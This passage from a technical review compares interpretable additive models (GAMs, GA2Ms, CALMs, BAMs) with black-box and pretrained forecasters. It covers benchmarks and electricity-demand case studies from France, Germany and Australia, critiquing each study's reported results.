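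Rudin also argued that if many models fit a data set about equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since every good model might need the same complicated interaction.

Her case is strongest for decisions where one error can do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts these with low-stakes uses such as online advertising, and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also argues that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know what they would have given up by using one. Forecasting the winter peak on a national grid is closer to the high-stakes case than forecasting yoghurt sales in one shop, which is more like advertising.

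### Tests on 20 and on 300 data sets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models on 20 data sets, half of them regression tasks and half yes-or-no classification. The other models were two simple ones (linear or logistic regression, and a decision tree) and five black boxes (random forests, the boosted-tree packages XGBoost and CatBoost, and two neural networks). The team tuned every model's settings and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs.

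They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility, because GAMs were competitive with the black boxes. Even if that is right, a black box could still be more accurate on many individual data sets.

Kruschel and colleagues also rated the models on six properties: whether the effects add up, whether the model uses few inputs, whether the effects are linear, smooth and monotonic, and whether people can view them as graphs. Researchers can check these properties by inspecting the model, so the ratings do not measure how well people understood the graphs.

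Dimitriadis and colleagues ran a much larger test of CoGA2M, their spline-based GA2M, on the 300 data sets of the TALENT benchmark, which comes with results for about 30 other models. CoGA2M includes every input and every pair of inputs, with no step for selecting pairs. For each, it combines straight-line and cubic splines at three levels of detail, with 4, 16 and 64 knots (the points where the pieces of a spline meet).

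CoGA2M came 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both kinds of classification. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe this as the top third, although 11th of 29 falls just outside it. They used the same settings on every data set, while the other models had been tuned extensively, and they coded categories as evenly spaced numbers, which probably hurt the model on data with many categories. But the average scores of CoGA2M and the models ranked above it were only slightly better than that of an ordinary neural network, so good models score about the same on many of the 300 data sets.

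### Holes in the training data

CoGA2M also lost less accuracy than LightGBM when the same team removed regions from the training data. A search algorithm chose each region to be as hard as possible for a simple model to predict from the remaining data.

The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test data, and negative for worse ones. On average across 22 data sets, CoGA2M's score fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws the 22 data sets at random, gave a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.49 for this difference (p = 0.006).

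Two data sets, laptop prices and "treasury", account for about 62% of the total gap, and without them the average gap is 0.10. Dimitriadis and colleagues meant to drop every data set where both models scored below zero in the held-out region, but they kept laptop prices, where CoGA2M scored −0.01 and LightGBM −2.36. Leaving out laptop prices reduces the average gap to 0.16, and a one-sided t-test on the remaining 21 data sets gives p of about 0.03. CoGA2M's score fell by less than LightGBM's on 17 of those 21, so its advantage looks real but smaller than the headline figure.

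The rule also favours CoGA2M, because it removed 12 data sets on which both models failed, and CoGA2M did worse than LightGBM on eight of them. On two sets of computer-activity data, CoGA2M had R² scores of about −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored between −5 and −6. An R² of −111 means that the squared error was 112 times that of predicting the average, yet the same model scored 0.985 on ordinary test data. Including these two sets would reverse the sign of the average gap between the models. CoGA2M usually performed better than LightGBM when there was a hole in the data, but its rare failures were far worse.

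The held-out regions also had data on all sides, unlike a record-cold evening. CoGA2M scales each input to between −1 and 1 and holds its splines at their edge values beyond that range, so only its plain linear and product terms keep changing. Their slope may not match that of the curve on the coldest evenings in the data. For a grid operator, the test is therefore more relevant to an unusual combination of familiar conditions, such as warm weather in December, than to a new extreme.

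### The new black boxes

Most of these comparisons set GAMs against boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Tabular foundation models, the pretrained networks that TabDistill uses to find interactions, now predict better than either. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 data sets and 99 entries. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten out of eleven comparisons between them.

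| Model | All 51 data sets | 13 regression sets | 38 classification sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 2,144 | 1,845 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 1,043 | 1,245 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,184 | 1,233 | 1,185 |

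With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform about equally well overall. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM but only 63 to the EBM. A study that runs its black-box models with default settings can therefore miss a trade-off that would appear with tuning and ensembling.

The additive model's disadvantage is larger in regression tasks, which include demand forecasting. With an Elo gap of 365 points, the tuned LightGBM should beat the tuned EBM about nine times in ten, but Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. Cheng and colleagues also report how much each model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each data set. In regression, it would fall by 16.4% for the tuned EBM, 10.6% for the tuned LightGBM and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM's error is therefore typically about 7% larger than LightGBM's and 19% larger than Kumo-Tabular's. These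 figures are rough because there are only 13 regression data sets.

The foundation models' lead may shrink in more realistic tests. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 data sets, some of which separate training and test data by time or by group instead of at random. Kumo-Tabular's lead over the tuned LightGBM in regression is 880 points on TabArena but 328 on BeyondArena. None of BeyondArena's 41 entries is a GAM, so the benchmark can't show whether additive models also catch up when the test data come from a later period.

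### Are accurate curves readable?

The other half of the supposed trade-off is intelligibility. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the component curves and heat maps of accurate GA2Ms are so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. In his EBM for survival on the *Titanic*, irregularities in the curves for age and fare hide the underlying trends.

In Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), each component must be a single hill or valley on a map of two inputs. Eight numbers define its shape and position: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and its width in four directions. Training selects the two inputs for each map. One small *Titanic* model has three maps, and the first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class.

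Koike compared a BAM with 15 maps with other models on six data sets. The RMSEs on the three regression sets were:

| Data set | EBM without pairs | BAM, 15 maps | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals per hour | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| California house prices ($100,000) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine ratings (points) | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 | 0.633 |

On bike rentals, BAM's error was a third lower than the single-curve model's, because the effect of the hour depends strongly on whether it is a working day. On house prices and wine, BAM was slightly worse than the single-curve model. Its error was higher than that of the EBM with pairs by 34% on bikes, 27% on house prices and 8% on wine. On bikes and house prices, BAM's simpler maps lost more accuracy than moving from a GA2M to XGBoost would have gained.

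Koike did not test whether people read the maps more accurately. Two of the three *Titanic* maps involve the passenger's sex, so a reader has to combine them to see the full effect of sex. Koike leaves overlap between components to future work. The hill shape also suits electricity demand poorly, because it falls to zero on every side of its peak. A heating term that peaked at −5 °C would predict less heating at −15 °C.

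### Several curves for one input

Conditionally additive local models (CALMs) still use single-input curves, but an input can have several, and a simple rule based on the other inputs decides which one applies. In the bike example from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8:00 the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122. EDF does something similar by hand when it fits a separate load model for each half-hour, which gives temperature 48 curves. But EDF's method splits the data for every input, while a CALM splits it only for inputs whose effect depends on other inputs, so humidity can keep one curve fitted to all the data.

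The software finds the rules in three steps:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost, to learn the interactions.
2. For each input, measure how much its effect on the black box's predictions varies from case to case. Where it varies a lot, look for a split in another input, such as working day or day off, that makes the effect more uniform.
3. Keep the splits that help most in reproducing the black box's predictions, then fit the curves to the real data by boosting.

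A stronger black box could therefore produce a better additive model. *Interpretability-by-Design* lists foundation models as an option for the first step.

A CALM can also express some three-input effects that pairwise terms cannot, because its rules can use two inputs. In one artificial example, the curve for one input took four different forms depending on the signs of two others. The GAM reached an R² of 0.48, the GA2M 0.71 and the CALM 0.99.

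The results on 24 real data sets were more modest. The CALM was clearly better than an EBM without pairs on 11 and never clearly worse. Against an EBM with pairs, it was clearly better on one, level on 12 and clearly worse on 11. In the typical regression task where XGBoost beat the GAM, the CALM closed 37% of the gap. It did so with about eight extra curves, while the EBM with pairs added about 14 surfaces in regression and 15 in classification.

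In the bike model, temperature has one curve for the hours up to 6:00 and another from 7:00, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 also changes the temperature contribution. This change adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the weather, and the hour curve leaves it out. Someone who reads only the hour curve across this boundary, which the plot marks with a dotted line, will underestimate the morning rise.

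In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour. They got 54% right with the CALM's plots and 34% with a GA2M's curve and heat maps. The study didn't balance the order in which people saw the two kinds of plot, so practice may account for part of the difference. Among the 13 who rated their machine-learning knowledge as advanced or expert, the figures were 65% and 31%, so that knowledge did little to help them read the heat maps.

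### Hundreds of surfaces

With 30 inputs, CoGA2M has 435 surfaces, and a full table of contributions for one forecast would have 466 lines. Selecting pairs automatically does not always keep the number small. The EBM that Koike used adds five pairwise terms per input by default, compared with 0.9 in the InterpretML settings described earlier, so 20 inputs produce 100 heat maps instead of 18.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of interpretability, including decomposability and simulatability. A model is decomposable if each part has a meaning of its own, and simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation. A GA2M with 435 surfaces is still decomposable but not simulatable.

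Splitting a forecast into components is also less useful when there are so many surfaces. In the GA2M for bike rentals, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven surfaces. On most working days, moving from 8:00 to 10:00 lowers the forecast by between 257 and 430 rentals, and no single graph shows why. An analyst could write a script that raises the temperature by one degree on every past winter evening and flags the cases where forecast demand goes up, but the same script would work on a neural network. The GA2M's contributions still add up exactly, and an analyst who changes one surface knows which forecasts will change and by how much.

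Load forecasters have mostly avoided this problem by choosing the terms themselves. The French formula produces the same six graphs for each of the 48 half-hours in a day, 288 in all, so someone who understands the graphs for 19:00 can quickly read those for 19:30. The formula has only two surfaces per half-hour, both involving temperature, and the forecasters had a reason for including each.

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with simple models, moving through GAMs to complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. In Koike's bike data, adding terms for pairs of variables to the single-variable curves halves the error, and XGBoost then cuts it by another 18%. In the house price data, the pairs cut the error by 16% and XGBoost gives no further improvement. A forecaster can add a model with only three or four hand-picked pairs to this comparison, to see how much of the gain remains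 when there are few enough graphs for colleagues to read.

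## How accurate are additive forecasters beside black-box ones?

On general tabular datasets, a tuned EBM's regression error was about 7% larger than LightGBM's. Demand forecasting differs because the test data always come later than the training data and recent demand carries information that weather and calendar inputs don't contain. Some comparisons give recent demand only to the black-box model, so part of the gap they measure comes from the inputs rather than the additive form.

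### The competition record

In the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions (GEFCom), teams forecast the same series from the same data. Zimmermann and Ziel recall that GAM entries reached the top three in 2012 and took the first two places in 2014. In 2012, Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude improved accuracy by 5% by training a machine-learning model on their GAM's errors.

The 2014 contest required forecasts of whole distributions. In their slides *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015) describe EDF's entry. For load between two days and a month ahead, they forecast the temperature first and then the load, and computed the quantiles with quantGAM from a fitted mean and variance. They combined many forecasters mainly for the electricity price task, where they ran autoregressive models, GAMs, random forests and boosted trees and updated their weights with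 a rule called ML-Poly as results came in. The rule gives more weight to a forecaster if its past errors were smaller than those of the mixture.

Zimmermann and Ziel also mention a later contest to forecast demand after the pandemic, in which winning entries again combined GAMs with other methods. In one of them, the GAM had a lower error than the autoregressive model, the linear regression and the neural network it was combined with.

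Contest results depend on the team as well as the model, and EDF's forecasters had worked with GAMs for years. Other methods have done better in more recent contests. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) notes that boosted trees were part of every winning solution in a contest on energy use in buildings and displaced deep networks among the top entries in M5, a retail sales contest.

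### A year ahead in 24 countries

Zimmermann and Ziel tested their GAM on hourly demand from 2015 to early 2024. They drew 100 start dates for each country. For each date, the models learned from the previous four years and forecast the next 52 weeks. The table adds up the mean absolute errors (the average size of a miss) of the 24 countries:

| Model | Summed error (GW) |
|---|---|
| GAM without the slowly drifting states | 16.0 |
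| Full GAM | 16.9 |
| Neural network | 17.6 |
| Same hour a year earlier | 20.5 |
| Decomposition into seasons, then exponential smoothing | 22.7 |
| Autoregressive model of weekly deviations | 30.1 |
| Linear regression with recent temperatures | 37.9 |
| Same hour a week earlier | 41.0 |

The neural network was the only close rival, and it beat the full GAM in eight of the 24 countries. In France their errors were within 1 MW of each other. But the network was very small, with one hidden layer and about half as many units as inputs, and it used the smoothed temperatures and holiday variables that Zimmermann and Ziel had built for the GAM. The results show that a GAM can match a basic network and easily beat the regressions that forecasters often use as benchmarks, but they give little evidence about stronger black boxes, because the study included no boosted trees or deep networks.

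In the Netherlands, simply using demand from a year earlier as the forecast gave an error of 0.844 GW, slightly lower than the full GAM's 0.852 GW. This contradicts the paper's claim that the GAMs beat every rival except the network in every country.

Dropping only the temperature terms raised the French error from 3.75 to 4.42 GW. Dropping only the holiday terms raised the German error from 2.38 to 2.71 GW but hardly changed the French one.

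Zimmermann and Ziel also report the errors of the grid operators' own day-ahead forecasts for every country except Belgium, where none were available. These errors add up to 8.1 GW, about half the full GAM's 16.4 GW for the same 23 countries. The operators forecast one day ahead and the GAM a whole year ahead, so the difference is mostly due to the GAM having a year's less information. The GAM's error was only 14% larger than the operator's in Germany, but four times as large in France, where heating drives demand and a year-ahead forecast can only be based on a typical January.

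In Estonia and the Netherlands, the year-ahead GAM was more accurate than the day-ahead forecasts. A year-ahead forecast uses less recent information, so the published day-ahead forecasts for those two countries probably have a persistent bias or cover a slightly different quantity. Zimmermann and Ziel's abstract describes the GAM's accuracy as "akin to" that of the day-ahead forecasts, which fits only about a quarter of the countries.

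Fitting the GAM to four years of hourly data took about five seconds on an ordinary laptop, against seven to nine seconds for the network. Zimmermann and Ziel cite deep networks in other studies that took between half an hour and an hour. Fitting time matters more to a company that refits thousands of substation models than to an operator with a single national series.

### Prophet and sudden changes in level

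*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) tested Prophet on two series. On a retail series with several seasonal patterns, Prophet was significantly more accurate than every other method tested. On a financial series, it was significantly less accurate than a random forest and ARIMA, a classical method that forecasts from recent values and recent errors.

The larger benchmark *Can time series forecasting be automated?* (2024) shows the same pattern. On one data set, Prophet's error was 450, compared with 1,310 for a trend line and 1,477 for exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones. On another, Prophet's error was 777, compared with 405 for an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model. On a few data sets, Prophet did not finish within the time limit.

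These results make sense because Prophet does not use recent values as inputs. The date is nearly all a forecaster needs when a series repeats its seasons around a steady trend. But when a series wanders, as prices do, the last value is often the best guess for the next, and Prophet uses it only as one more point in fitting its curve.

Suppose a shop has sold 1,000 units a day for three years, and sales jumped to 1,200 a month ago when a housing estate opened nearby. By default, Prophet allows changepoints only in the first 80% of the record, so the trend's slope cannot change in the last 219 days. If the trend was flat until the last changepoint, the best-fitting slope after it gives a forecast of about 1,077 for tomorrow, rising by 0.35 units a day. The forecast would take almost another year to reach 1,200, and would then overshoot. A model that carries over 80% of yesterday's error would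 have forecast 1,160 for the day after the jump.

Frequent refitting helps only a little, because each refit still uses the same inflexible line to fit a jump in the data. *Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices* (2021) refitted Prophet to all the data so far before forecasting each following week.

Reacting to the latest demand level is also risky over a long horizon, as the states in Zimmermann and Ziel's GAM showed after demand dropped in spring 2020. Recent demand is therefore most useful for forecasting a few days ahead.

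### A day ahead in France

*GraphToolbox* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how much the inputs matter. It is a software package for forecasting with graph neural networks, in which each region is a point in a graph and its forecast can draw on data from linked regions. At midnight, every model forecast French demand for the 48 half-hours of the coming day. The models that needed training used data from 2015 to 2017, with 2018 for choosing settings, and the test year was 2019. Models with weather inputs used observed weather, not forecasts.

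| Model | Uses recent demand | RMSE, national demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Same half-hour yesterday | yes | 4,507 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | yes | 1,647 |
| GAM, one per region | no | 1,200 |
| TAM, one per region | no | 1,062 |
| Best of 46 graph networks | yes | 881 |
| XGBoost, trained on all regions together | yes | 805 |
| Graph network, updated daily | yes | 752 |
| TAM, updated daily | through the updates | 751 |

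TAM is a newer additive model with a joint term for temperature and weekends and separately tuned smoothing for each component. With fixed curves, its error was 32% larger than XGBoost's, and the ordinary GAM's was 49% larger. These two results alone would suggest that additive models are much less accurate than black-box ones.

Campagne and colleagues updated TAM daily with a Kalman filter, which revises a model's weights a little after every new observation, and cut its error by 29%, to 751 MW. The best graph network, also updated daily, averaged 752 MW over five training runs, none of which differed significantly from the updated TAM. TAM had trailed mostly because it lacked information about recent demand, and it caught up without extra interactions.

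The updated TAM's lead over XGBoost is less meaningful, because XGBoost was not updated during 2019 and might also have improved with daily updates. Averaging the forecasts of the five updated graph networks gave an error of 678 MW, lower than that of any additive model in the test.

### Pretrained time-series models

A pretrained time-series model is a large neural network trained on a huge, varied collection of series. Given part of a new series, called the context, it forecasts what comes next without further training. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) describes Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, forecasts 21 quantiles and can also use inputs such as weather forecasts and holidays. TabPFN-TS does the same job with a model made for tables, turning each hour into a row with calendar columns.

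In the French test, both additive models were well ahead of Chronos-2. A companion study, *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026), added two newer pretrained models, t0-gamma and Timestral. Their RMSEs were 1,724 and 1,864 MW, against 1,200 MW for the regional GAM. On MAPE, t0-gamma was much closer to the GAM, at 1.83% against 1.67%. A large gap in RMSE beside a small gap in MAPE usually comes from a few very large misses. One likely cause is that these two models used at most the last 1,024 half-hours, about three weeks, as context. That window seldom includes a public holiday, so the models have little data on how French demand responds to one, whereas the GAM had three years of data.

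The ranking reversed when there was little history to train on. The same study forecast the total load of 500 low-voltage feeders (local supply lines) in Britain, using nine days of training data and no weather inputs. The errors were 145 kWh for t0-gamma, 158 kWh for Timestral, 170 kWh for Chronos-2 and 224 kWh for the better of the two additive models. With so little data, the additive model was reduced to a linear regression on the weekday and the previous day's load, so this was hardly a test of a GAM. The test period was also only four days.

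Obermeier and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on 54 energy data sets, including load, prices, solar and wind power, heat and vehicle charging. They forecast one to three days ahead, using only weather forecasts that would have been available at the time. They measured error as RMSE divided by the average size of the series. Chronos-2 had a median error of 0.472, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for a random forest, although XGBoost and the random forest had both trained on each series' full history. On the load series alone, the error was 0.038 for Chronos-2 and 0.052 for the better of two XGBoost versions.

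This is strong evidence that pretrained models beat tuned trees on typical energy data, but Obermeier and colleagues left out statistical models by design, so the benchmark includes no GAM. Each series also had a test period of 4,500 steps, about seven weeks of quarter-hourly data, though a few longer series showed no notable seasonal effect.

In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS on the load of TransnetBW, the transmission grid operator in south-west Germany, where load peaks at about 14 GW. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, had a mean absolute error of 150 MW when trained on almost nine years of local data and 213 MW when trained on one. With no local training, Chronos-2 had an error of 156 MW and TabPFN-TS 163 MW. The only other method compared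 was a simple rule that repeated the load from the last day of the same type.

None of these tests compares a pretrained model with a GAM like EDF's, which has flexible weather terms and past demand in the same formula. For a large grid with years of records, the evidence favours the additive model, since it was more accurate in France even without past demand as an input. For a new substation with a few weeks of data, a pretrained model is probably the better choice.

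### Combining additive models with graph networks

Amara-Ouali (2025), in *"Explainable" neural networks to model electricity consumption in a decentralised grid*, gives a reason to combine GAMs with graph networks. GAMs struggle with dependence between places, while graph networks handle it but are hard to interpret.

The simplest way to combine a graph network with TAM is to reconcile their forecasts. The network's twelve regional forecasts add up to one national forecast, and TAM can supply another. Reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts until they agree, making the largest changes to those with the largest past errors. Campagne and colleagues estimated the weights for these adjustments from errors in 2018. In the 2019 test, reconciling the graph network with TAM cut the network's error from 881 to 784 MW, even though TAM's own error was 1,062 MW. If the two models' errors had been unrelated,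 the best weighted average would have had an error of about 680 MW, so the models seem to share some, but far from all, of their errors. Reconciling the network with XGBoost instead gave a lower error of 747 MW.

The reconciled forecast is only partly readable. An operator can still inspect TAM's components, but not the adjustment that the network's forecasts introduce.

The additive model can also help to build the graph. One option in *GraphToolbox* links regions whose fitted curves of load against temperature are similar. An automatic search chose this graph for one of three networks, but that network's error on the test year barely changed, from 932 MW before the search to 939 MW after it. Another option is an additive graph network, which resembles a neural additive model but has one subnetwork for each group of inputs.

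The graph may add little to a graph neural network's accuracy. In ten French networks, removing the links between regions raised the average error only from 951 to 984 MW. On the British feeders, most of the advantage over separate models came from training one shared model on all the feeders. An additive model could also share its curves across feeders with short records, which would be worth trying before building a graph. *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) also found that simpler models stayed competitive in some cases.

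### Can an explained black box replace an additive model?

Hertel and colleagues argue that pretrained models can be transparent enough for grid operation if SHAP explains each forecast. Because these models still run when some inputs are missing, the method can divide the inputs into seven groups and run the model on all 128 combinations of present and missing groups. The groups are the last day of load, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, all older load, the holiday flag, the temperature and the sunshine. If every group is missing, the forecast is the average load over roughly the past year. Explaining a forecast took about five seconds for Chronos-2 and six minutes for TabPFN-TS.

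The results match what forecasters know about demand. On cold days, a drop in temperature from the previous day raised the forecast. More sunshine lowered it because rooftop solar panels supply part of the demand. The forecast also fell on holidays and rose when people returned to work.

The explanations can also help diagnose errors. On 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas break, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand. The SHAP values showed that the low load of the previous day, a public holiday, had pulled the forecast down.

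But past load accounted for 89% of the total attribution for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS, while temperature got less than 4% in both. An additive forecaster would split most of that 89% into trend, time of year, weekday and weather. The explanation instead splits it into four blocks of past load, each mixing all of these effects. This is a larger version of the lagged-load problem in the cold-spell example. An analyst can remove lagged load from an additive model and still have a forecaster, as the French test shows, but removing past load from Chronos-2 leaves it with almost no information about the local grid.

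The SHAP values are exact in the sense that they use every combination of the seven groups, but they are still averages. As an invented example, suppose the average load is 55 GW. Given only the past load, the model forecasts 60 GW. Given only tomorrow's temperature, it forecasts 56 GW, because temperature alone doesn't show how strongly this grid responds to cold. Given both, it forecasts 63 GW. Temperature adds 1 GW if it comes first and 3 GW if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 2 GW, and gives past load the other 6 GW. But removing temperature from the full model would lower the forecast by 3 GW. In an additive model without interactions, temperature's SHAP value would equal the change from removing it.

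Two accurate models can also attribute the same pattern to different inputs. Chronos-2 picked up the weekly pattern from past load, so the holiday flag, which also marks Sundays, had little influence on its Sunday forecasts. TabPFN-TS relied on the flag. An operator comparing the two would see a "Sunday effect" in the table for TabPFN-TS but not in the one for Chronos-2. GAMs have the same problem when inputs overlap, but an analyst can choose a GAM's inputs and refit it in seconds to see whether the effect moves.

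Hertel and colleagues' evidence therefore supports using SHAP to check that a pretrained model responds sensibly and to investigate individual forecast errors. It does not show that SHAP explanations can replace additive components, and the study did not test the explanations with operators.

### N-BEATS: readable output, opaque path

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) tried to make a deep network produce components directly. Their model, *N-BEATS*, forecasts a series from its own past values alone. It consists of blocks, each with a four-layer network that reads a window of recent values and outputs a few coefficients. Multiplying fixed curves by these coefficients gives the block's part of the forecast. Each block also reconstructs the part of the input window it has accounted for, and the next block works on what is left. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' parts.

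The interpretable version has two groups of blocks:

1. The trend blocks can only produce a low-degree polynomial, such as $\theta_0 + \theta_1 t + \theta_2 t^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 to almost 1 over the forecast period.
2. The season blocks then work on what remains and can only produce a sum of sine and cosine waves.

The restriction barely reduced accuracy. On the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, the interpretable version had a symmetric MAPE (which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value) of 11.174%, against 11.168% for the unrestricted version. Both beat the competition's winner, which had 11.374%. On a set of tourism series, the interpretable version was slightly worse, with a MAPE of 18.97% against 18.47%.

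However, the split is less informative than a GAM's. Each wave has to repeat a whole number of times within the forecast period. In an 18-month forecast the waves last 18, 9, 6 months and so on, so the network has to build a 12-month cycle from waves of other lengths. In a 24-hour forecast, a weekly or yearly season cannot appear as a season and shows up in the level instead. Both groups of blocks can also add a constant, and no centring rule determines which one gets it.

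The reported scores come from the median forecast of 180 models, which generally does not equal the median trend plus the median season. An analyst who wants parts that add up exactly would have to use a single model or take the mean of all 180.

The main limitation of N-BEATS in this form is that a deep network produces its trend and seasonal coefficients. A manager can see that the forecast has a trend of +3% and a December peak, but not which past values led to the +3%. With one more day of data, the trend could be +1%, and no curve would show why. The hierarchical neural additive models for retail have a similar opaque step, but they attach each contribution to a named input such as price or promotion. N-BEATS in this form has no such inputs, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how a night 5 °C colder would change demand.

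## What do grid operators gain from the components?

An operator can use an additive forecaster to estimate how a night 5 °C colder would change demand by changing only the weather contributions. Separate components also let analysts estimate what demand would have been in normal weather, and tell whether a bad forecast came from the weather service or the load model. When people's habits change suddenly, as they did in France in 2020 and 2022, analysts have only a few numbers to adjust.

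### Who has used additive forecasters

EDF has the longest public record with GAMs. In slides for a 2015 talk, *Some Statistical Modeling Problems at EDF*, Goude, Nédellec and Hebrail called GAMs a good compromise between complexity and adaptivity, but listed forecasts that adapt to sudden breaks as an open question. In 2020, Obst and colleagues still described GAMs as EDF's lead forecasting tool.

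In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) tested a daily-updated GAM for French demand. Dumas works at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, and Thorey at Enedis, which runs most of the local networks. The test used past data, so the paper shows that the grid companies are still developing additive models, but not that RTE uses one in its control room today.

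In Australia, *Density forecasting for long-term peak electricity demand* (Hyndman and Fan, 2008) combined additive models with simulated temperatures, a method that forecasters had used for South Australia's peak demand since 2007. *Short-term load forecasting based on a semi-parametric additive model* (Fan and Hyndman, 2010) forecast half-hourly demand up to seven days ahead and reported that the system operator had implemented the model on site. The public software, Hyndman and Fan's *Monash Electricity Forecasting Model*, dates from 2016.

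The approach is still used in network planning. AusNet, which distributes electricity in the state of Victoria, adapted its current method from the Monash model, according to its *Demand Forecasting Methodology* (2025) and a review by the consultancy CIE (2025). The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) may no longer use the approach for its daily forecasts. Akman (2025), in *Recent Developments in Incorporating Weather for Operational Forecasting at AEMO*, refers only to the "best performing Machine Learning model", which could be of any type.

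### Rerunning a forecast under different weather

AEMO's weather scenario tool passes 12 versions of the weather forecast to the demand model and shows analysts the spread of the results. Each version is a physically consistent course of temperature and seven other weather variables over the next 36 hours.

Akman gives the example of New South Wales on 14 March 2024. The main weather forecast had a peak of 30 °C, with cool air arriving at 2 pm. One scenario had a peak of 33 °C and later cool air, and another had the cool air arriving at 1 pm. The 12 demand forecasts differed by up to about 1,500 MW. The cool air arrived at 1:30 pm, more sharply than forecast, and demand was about 600 MW below the main day-ahead forecast.

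A computer can run any forecaster 12 times for this exercise, but an additive model also itemises the difference between two scenarios. If one is 900 MW higher, an analyst can see how much of the difference comes from the current temperature and how much from the smoothed temperatures that represent the slow response of buildings.

The smoothed temperatures also make it easy to set up a scenario incorrectly. In the French formula, a full cold day lowers them by 19:00, so an analyst who lowers only the 19:00 temperature underestimates the extra heating. The lagged-load terms cause a similar problem from the second day onwards, because they should then use the first day's scenario demand instead of its original forecast.

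The model that de Vilmarest and colleagues tested is simpler to use for weather scenarios because its formula contains no lagged loads. A weather scenario changes only four terms: a surface over date and temperature, two smoothed temperatures, and cloud cover. Recent demand affects the forecast through daily updates to the terms' weights, and these weights are the same in every scenario.

Planners use the same idea over longer horizons. AusNet forecasts the highest and lowest demand on each substation and feeder for the next 15 years, in these steps:

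1. Estimate how half-hourly demand per customer depends on weather and the calendar.
2. Create 200 scenarios for future weather and calendar effects by resampling past data.
3. Calculate demand per customer in each scenario and multiply it by the forecast number of customers.
4. Subtract the expected output of rooftop solar panels, then add the demand from electric vehicles and from homes that switch from gas to electricity.
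5. Record the highest and lowest demand in each scenario, by year and season.

A planner can then find the peak that has a 10% chance of being exceeded, which is roughly the level that 20 of the 200 scenarios exceed. AusNet also uses a GAM to estimate solar output per unit of panel capacity from three measures of sunlight. Without this step, the model could not separate the effect of more solar panels on falling midday demand from the effect of lower electricity use.

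Electric vehicles and gas switching are added to the forecast as separate amounts because the historical data contain too little of either to fit a curve. AEMO (2025) has also begun to forecast data centres as a separate component in its long-term method. A planner can add such a projection to the fitted curves without refitting them, provided the trend curve doesn't already include some of the same growth.

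### Demand corrected for the weather

Demand may fall because people use less electricity at a given temperature or because the winter is mild. To tell these apart, an analyst subtracts the weather contribution for the actual temperature and adds the one for a normal temperature. If demand on the invented evening was 63.0 GW at 1 °C and the normal temperature for the date is 3 °C, the corrected demand is 62.2 GW.

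In the summer of 2022, during the energy crisis, gas was scarce after the invasion of Ukraine, many French nuclear plants were offline, and the government asked people to save energy. To estimate how much electricity the French had saved, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, fitted a GAM with temperature and seasonal terms to data from 2014 to 2017. They used it to predict what demand would have been from 2018 to early 2023, and subtracted this prediction from actual demand.

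An algorithm searched the differences for dates when their average shifted. The two clearest were 10 October 2022, at the start of the savings period, and 15 March 2020, at the start of the first lockdown. From 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, demand averaged 10.6% below the prediction. RTE itself estimated that consumption fell 9% that winter.

The two figures are close, but the 10.6% is measured against habits from 2014 to 2017, so it includes any fall in demand between then and the crisis, for example from better lighting and appliances. It also doesn't separate the causes of the savings, because high prices, public appeals and closed factories would all appear in the same remainder.

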